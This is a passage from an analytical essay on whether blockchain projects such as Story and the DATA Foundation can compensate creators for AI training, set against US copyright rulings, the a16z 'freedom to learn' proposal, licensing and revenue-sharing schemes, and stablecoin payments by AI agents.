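Story began with plenty of money and some goodwill from writers. In *Can Blockchain Solve AI’s Copyright Problem?*, a column for self-published authors, Holloway thought its $2.25 billion valuation seemed ridiculous, but not the idea itself. He was encouraged that Story's founder, S.Y. Lee, had earlier started a popular self-publishing platform, and reported that comics platforms were already using Story.

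The blockchain opened in February 2025. In June 2026 the project renamed itself the DATA Foundation, turned to AI training data and launched Trace, a registry that records where each piece of data came from, whether the contributor consented and what rights come with it. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Sui pays $30M as DATA Network leaves its own chain* that in October the project announced it would retire its own blockchain and move to another, Sui, whose foundation is investing $30 million in the project. A spokesperson said that running a blockchain for a single purpose meant bearing all the costs of security and infrastructure. The foundation says the investment was separate from the decision to move.

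This bears on the claim that a blockchain "can't be evil". Someone who registered a drawing with Story in 2025, expecting the rules to stay the same, now has to rely on the foundation to move the record and its terms to Sui. The partners have promised to publish a timeline and a transition plan for token holders, but they have set no date for the move. The new arrangement may well be better and cheaper for everyone, but a few people in charge chose it for ordinary business reasons, much as they would at a company.

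The new business also serves different people. In the press release for the Sui deal, Brave New Coin's *DATA Network joins Sui and Walrus to scale the supply chain* (2026), the foundation treats the open internet as already scraped and looks for data that never appeared there, such as a nurse describing a patient's night or a dashcam recording of a wet commute in Jakarta. These contributors may deserve payment as much as anyone, but they aren't the recipe sites and blogs whose loss of visitors worries Dixon. The business is also uncomfortably close to producing the made-to-order training material that he told McKinsey he found depressing. The foundation would answer that its contributors consent and keep a record of their rights.

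It is hard to tell how much anyone has earned. A representative told Chowdhary that Trace had made more than 270 million registrations in about four months. At the June launch, announced in Brave New Coin's *The DATA Foundation Launches to Tackle AI’s Multi-Billion Dollar Training Data Bottleneck* (2026), the foundation claimed 1.5 billion records from a single partner, the data marketplace Kled. It is unclear how the two figures relate. Both count records that people have put in, so they show only that the system can hold many records. The foundation says Trace settles payments to contributors, but Chowdhary's report names no AI company that has bought the data and gives no total for what contributors have received.

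Investors still back the general idea. SignSplit launched in October 2026 with $400 million and a promise to help people get paid for their contributions to AI, according to *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid* (Wheatley, 2026). But investors' funding is little evidence of what AI companies will pay.

### The investor's interest

White complains that Dixon's book never identifies a blockchain project that provides a non-speculative service at any real scale. She says he offers weak arguments for using a blockchain to compensate creators and ignores the projects that have already tried and failed. Dixon partly conceded her wider point in March 2025, when he told Cowen blockchains had so far succeeded "mostly in financial applications", such as stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency like the dollar.

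Karpf shares White's complaint about undisclosed investments. He adds that Dixon can hardly imagine any check on the big technology companies other than venture-backed start-ups, and that he neglects how competition law helped open up the computer industry. That criticism also applies to the remedy for creators, since a regulator could require AI companies to bargain with them without anyone issuing a token.

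Dixon disclosed to George that his firm had invested in Story, and said the answer to the broken covenant "doesn't have to be a crypto-based solution". Even Karpf thinks he believes what he writes and means well. Investors put money into ideas they believe in, so the investment alone doesn't show that the idea is bad. But it does give Dixon a reason to consider a blockchain first, and his firm's forecasts have been too hopeful before. Tomlin recalls that in 2021 one of its partners expected games like Axie Infinity to bring in the next hundreds of millions, or even billions, of crypto users.

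On 22 October 2026, ten days after the Sui deal, Dixon announced his fund's new name in a post titled *a16z Frontier*. He wrote that the fund would invest more broadly, and that it now makes more sense to define companies by what they do than by the technology they use. He said blockchains would still play "a significant role", particularly in payments, transactions between machines and starting new networks. He also expects AI to enable new networks in which people and AI agents work and trade together.

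The post doesn't mention the covenant, Story or how creators will get paid. Twenty months earlier, in February 2025, Dixon had told George that much of his focus was on new incentive systems like Story. The omission doesn't mean he has abandoned the remedy, since the post is a short fund announcement and he calls the ideas in it "examples, not boundaries".

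## Copyright, licensing and other ways to pay creators

Dixon concedes in George and Dixon that the broken covenant with creators could be fixed without crypto. He thinks a judge might settle how copyright applies to AI within five years or so, but he considers it more likely that Congress will pass "some compromise between media and tech industries" that rewards creators and lets AI systems exist.

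Dixon frames the legal question as whether an AI system copies data or learns from it during training. Usually it does both, because a company has to copy a web page before a model can learn from it. US courts therefore ask whether the copying was fair use. They consider its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much the company took, and the effect on the market for the original. A judge can believe that a model learns much as a student does and still find that the company had no right to the copy.

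### What the courts have decided

Judge William Alsup reached almost exactly that result in June 2025, in a lawsuit that authors had brought against Anthropic. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that he found training on the books to be fair use, but not building a library of pirated copies. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that the court approved the deal in July 2026. The settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

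Mills calls the sum a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material, but Anthropic paid it because it had pirated the books. If it had bought and scanned a second-hand copy of each, it would have owed the authors nothing under Alsup's ruling. A cooking site that anyone can read for free is in an even weaker position, because nobody needs to pirate it.

In the same week, another federal judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors presented too little evidence that Meta's models hurt the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence before each judge. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had said that some training may be fair use and some may not.

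The first appeals court ruling on the question came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that Ross's contractors used headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with passages from judgments. Ross argued that its use was new because its customers never saw a headnote. The court replied that both companies used headnotes to help people find the law, and that Ross meant to replace Westlaw.

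Ross had also relied on the Google Books case, which Google won after scanning whole libraries. By Brinsa's account, the Third Circuit answered that Google's search tool served a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them. Ross's product sent nobody to Westlaw. This reasoning is close to Dixon's covenant, because it gives a search engine that sends visitors to the pages it copies a better defence than an AI system that keeps them.

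This ruling is narrower than it may seem. Ross's system only returned passages from judgments and wrote no text of its own. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". As the judge states it, the holding concerns a would-be direct competitor using the material for a very similar purpose. Mills reports it more broadly, as if training could never be fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging.

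Lawyers nevertheless expect to test the Third Circuit's reasoning on generative AI almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the view of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group. Not all writers agree, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

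### Will Congress settle it?

Dixon prefers Congress to the courts partly because lawsuits are slow. On The Network State Podcast in January 2024, he predicted five to ten years of lawsuits in which people would search 200-year-old laws for something implicit about AI. That month he told Albergotti (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto boss isn’t backing down*, that judges would probably make the correct legal decision, but asked, "is it the right societal decision?" On Conversations with Tyler, he compared AI with crypto, which was fought over in the courts for four years before Congress took it up.

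Congress passed a stablecoin law in July 2025, so the precedent is real. But the crypto industry broadly wanted that law, whereas the two sides of the copyright dispute want opposite laws. Tech Policy Press' *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright* asks Congress to declare training on public data fair use and to start work on opt-out standards. A submission to a Senate hearing, published by GovInfo, says it would be reckless for Congress to intervene against rights holders. It also complains that Google's AI summaries are already taking traffic from original sources. Lee (2025), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee that July, urged courts, Congress and the states to be cautious because of the national interest in AI. Days later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training AI on their work without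 consent. None of these proposals has become law.

The administration has backed the AI companies. Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, describes how it adopted their argument for training without payment and presented it in court. Shimel, a publisher himself, objects that publishers are being asked to finance a national project.

Dixon's forecast runs to about 2030, so it could still come true. But a compromise between the media and technology industries might not do much for the sites he worries about, such as the recipe site, which belongs to neither industry and has no lobbyist. A speaker at a Silicon Flatirons conference (2026) observed that the lawsuits have exposed a divide between creative workers and the companies that own the rights.

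### The freedom to learn

Dixon's firm, a16z, set out its position in a policy paper on the freedom to learn, written by Matt Perault and published on 11 February 2026. Perault extends that freedom to machines. Under his proposal, a company would not need permission to train a model on an open web page or to have a model summarise the page for a user. The company couldn't break through a paywall, and copyright would still forbid outputs that reproduce too much of the original. But a site's terms of service couldn't ban training that copyright law permits.

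Perault wants creators to be able to earn money. AI companies already pay for some material that isn't public, and he expects them to license uses that go beyond fair use, such as showing long passages from an article or letting fans remix songs and interact with a film's superheroes. Publishers could also attach machine-readable preferences to their work. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the body responsible for robots.txt, has a group working on the details. AI developers would decide whether to respect the preferences.

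Dixon asks for new incentives rather than wider copyright, but in his a16z crypto op-ed he also promises creators "the ability to decide how others, including AI systems, can use their work". Under Perault's rules, they couldn't decide whether AI companies train on it. A company could train on an illustrator's openly posted drawings whatever licence she attached to them, and the members of Dixon's bargaining pool could refuse only by taking their work off the open web.

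Creators would then have to get their bargaining power from paywalls and logins, which lead to the siloed internet that Dixon told McKinsey he found depressing. Perault also warns that publishers may lock up more of the web if they have no other choice. But the payments he has in mind are mostly for private data and famous characters, which a small open recipe site doesn't have.

The firm replies that a duty to buy licences would favour large companies over startups. In its podcast on data access, a16z describes access to data as a form of startup capital. Google can afford lawyers and a thousand separate contracts, and a company of six people can't, so a rule meant to restrain large companies could protect them. Dixon made the same argument to McKinsey about Europe's privacy law, which he says was a huge benefit to Facebook and Google. Ross supports the firm's argument, because it closed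 in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal.

This is a strong argument against individually negotiated contracts, but a weaker one against paying at all. If every AI company owed 2 percent of its revenue, a startup earning $1 million would pay $20,000 and a company earning $10 billion would pay $200 million. Startups already have to pay for other inputs, such as chips and engineers. Perault could answer that nobody charges a person for learning from an open web page, but a person who visits the page may see its ads or subscribe.

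### Who would pay, and for what

Publishers, technology companies and scholars have come up with several other ways to pay creators, or at least to let them refuse.

| Scheme | Who pays | For which use | Who can join | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licensing deal | One AI company | Whatever the contract covers | In practice, large publishers | Courts |
| Charge per crawl | The crawler's operator | Each page fetched | Customers of the blocking service | The service, by blocking |
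| Machine-readable terms | AI companies that accept them | Training, answering or both | Any site | Nobody, without blocking or a court |
| Collective licence | AI companies | Whatever the group agrees | Members | The group, through the courts |
| Revenue sharing | An AI search service | Mostly answering | Publishers it accepts | The service itself |
| New right over training | AI developers | Training | Copyright owners | Courts |
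| Right to refuse AI summaries | Nobody | Answering | Sites in the search index | Competition regulator |

Direct deals pay the most to creators who can get them. C4SIF's *All-In Podcast Concerned but Confused about IP and AI Training* (2025) reports that Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million a year for a licence that includes the newspaper's recipes. The investor Jason Calacanis hopes that such deals will let news outlets hire more journalists, which seems plausible for outlets of that size. A deal would make little sense for the hypothetical recipe site from earlier, because an hour with a lawyer would cost more than the $384 a year it lost to AI Overviews.

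Sites can also charge AI companies per crawl, which requires no negotiation. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system in which a site sets a price and an AI crawler that requests a page must pay it to get access. Cloudflare collects the money. This suits small sites well, particularly because Cloudflare also began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Perault opposes default opt-outs by intermediaries because he thinks they take the decision away from users, but the owners of small sites are the least likely to look for the setting.

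At a cent a page, the recipe site would have to sell 3,200 pages a month to replace the $32 it lost, and an AI company that keeps a copy may not come back for a while. A larger problem is that Google, the company behind the best-measured loss of clicks, is the hardest one to charge. It uses the same crawler for ordinary search and for AI Overviews, so a site that blocked the crawler until Google paid would also be blocking ordinary search.

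Machine-readable terms are cheaper still. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025 with backing from Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, lets a site add licence terms and a price to its robots.txt file. A blogger can do this in an afternoon. As with the rest of robots.txt, compliance is voluntary unless a court or a blocking service enforces the terms. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers' October 2026 suit against Anthropic includes claims that the company got around technical protections.

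Collective licensing is the closest of these to Dixon's pool, and it is much older than blockchains. In the United States, ASCAP and BMI license songs on behalf of huge numbers of writers, so a radio station doesn't have to find each one. Both have worked for decades under antitrust settlements with the government, and a federal court can set the price if they can't agree with a music user. That deals with the cartel problem and with buyers who won't settle, but radio stations have to pay because the law clearly requires a licence, and AI companies may not need one. Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose removing that doubt with a law that would let copyright owners opt out and put a levy on AI providers to pay those who stay in. A levy could pay people who never negotiate, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money.

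Some AI search services share revenue voluntarily. Perplexity announced in August 2025 that it would set aside $42.5 million for publishers and give them 80 percent of the income from Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription. With a million subscribers, publishers would receive $48 million a year, and the recipe site would need 1/125,000 of that to recover its $384. A popular site might earn that much if Perplexity accepted it, but the first partners were well-known news organizations such as CNN and Le Monde. Like YouTube, Perplexity decides who qualifies and can change the terms.

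Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a new legal right called "learnright". Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* describes it as a seventh exclusive right in copyright law, which would require AI companies to license work at market rates before training on it. According to RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, the scholars argue that current law can't support a workable licensing market, however the lawsuits end. If they are right, Dixon has good reason to look for a solution outside the courts.

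Learnright would let creators refuse to have their work used for training, which Perault's rules would not. But it is poorly suited to Dixon's long tail. It covers training, while the best evidence of lost visits concerns the answers AI systems give. US copyright doesn't protect a bare list of ingredients, so an AI system could still tell people what goes into a cake. The payment would go to whoever owns the text, which on Stack Overflow means the programmers who wrote the posts, not the site that needs the visitors.

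Competition rules deal more directly with AI answers. In January 2026 the UK's competition regulator proposed making Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving search, a rule Judge Mehta had declined to impose in the United States. It would cover small sites as well as large ones, and nobody would have to work out what each page contributed to an answer. But if one recipe site refuses, Google can summarise another, and the first site loses both the click and the citation. Sites with unique content gain more from refusing. For other sites, the right is valuable only if many use it together, so they would again need a group legally allowed to bargain for them.

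A blockchain would add little to most of these schemes. Cloudflare can count crawls in an ordinary database, and a text file can hold licence terms. A shared record might help members of a collective check that its managers had paid them correctly, but an auditor could also check this.

### Payments by AI agents

The case for blockchains is stronger when the buyer is software. In March 2025 Dixon told Cowen that his firm had just invested in stablecoin infrastructure for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks and may spend money for their users. Suppose an agent requests a page that costs two cents. The site's server replies with the price, the agent sends two cents in stablecoins, and the server confirms the payment and releases the page. In May 2025 Coinbase, a crypto exchange, published x402, an open standard for such payments.

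The agent and the site don't need an account with each other or a company that both have joined. This could help rarely visited sites, since an agent might visit a small foreign site once and never return. A card payment often carries a fixed fee of around 30 cents, which rules out a two-cent sale, but even the one-cent transfer fee that Dixon quotes would take half the price. The agent could save on fees by paying once a month, but then somebody has to track what it owes, and Cloudflare can do that in dollars.

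Dixon supports his general case for stablecoins with a Visa dashboard that showed $3.5 trillion in transactions in one month. That figure covers all stablecoin transfers, including traders moving money, so it doesn't measure how much agents pay for content. a16z crypto's *AI needs crypto* describes agents as only starting to transact the way people do, and there is little public evidence of them buying web pages in large numbers. Dixon also mentions unsettled questions about identity checks and about who is liable when an agent spends money.

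Cheap payments don't give the agent a reason to pay, either. It will skip a recipe that costs two cents if another site offers a similar one for free.
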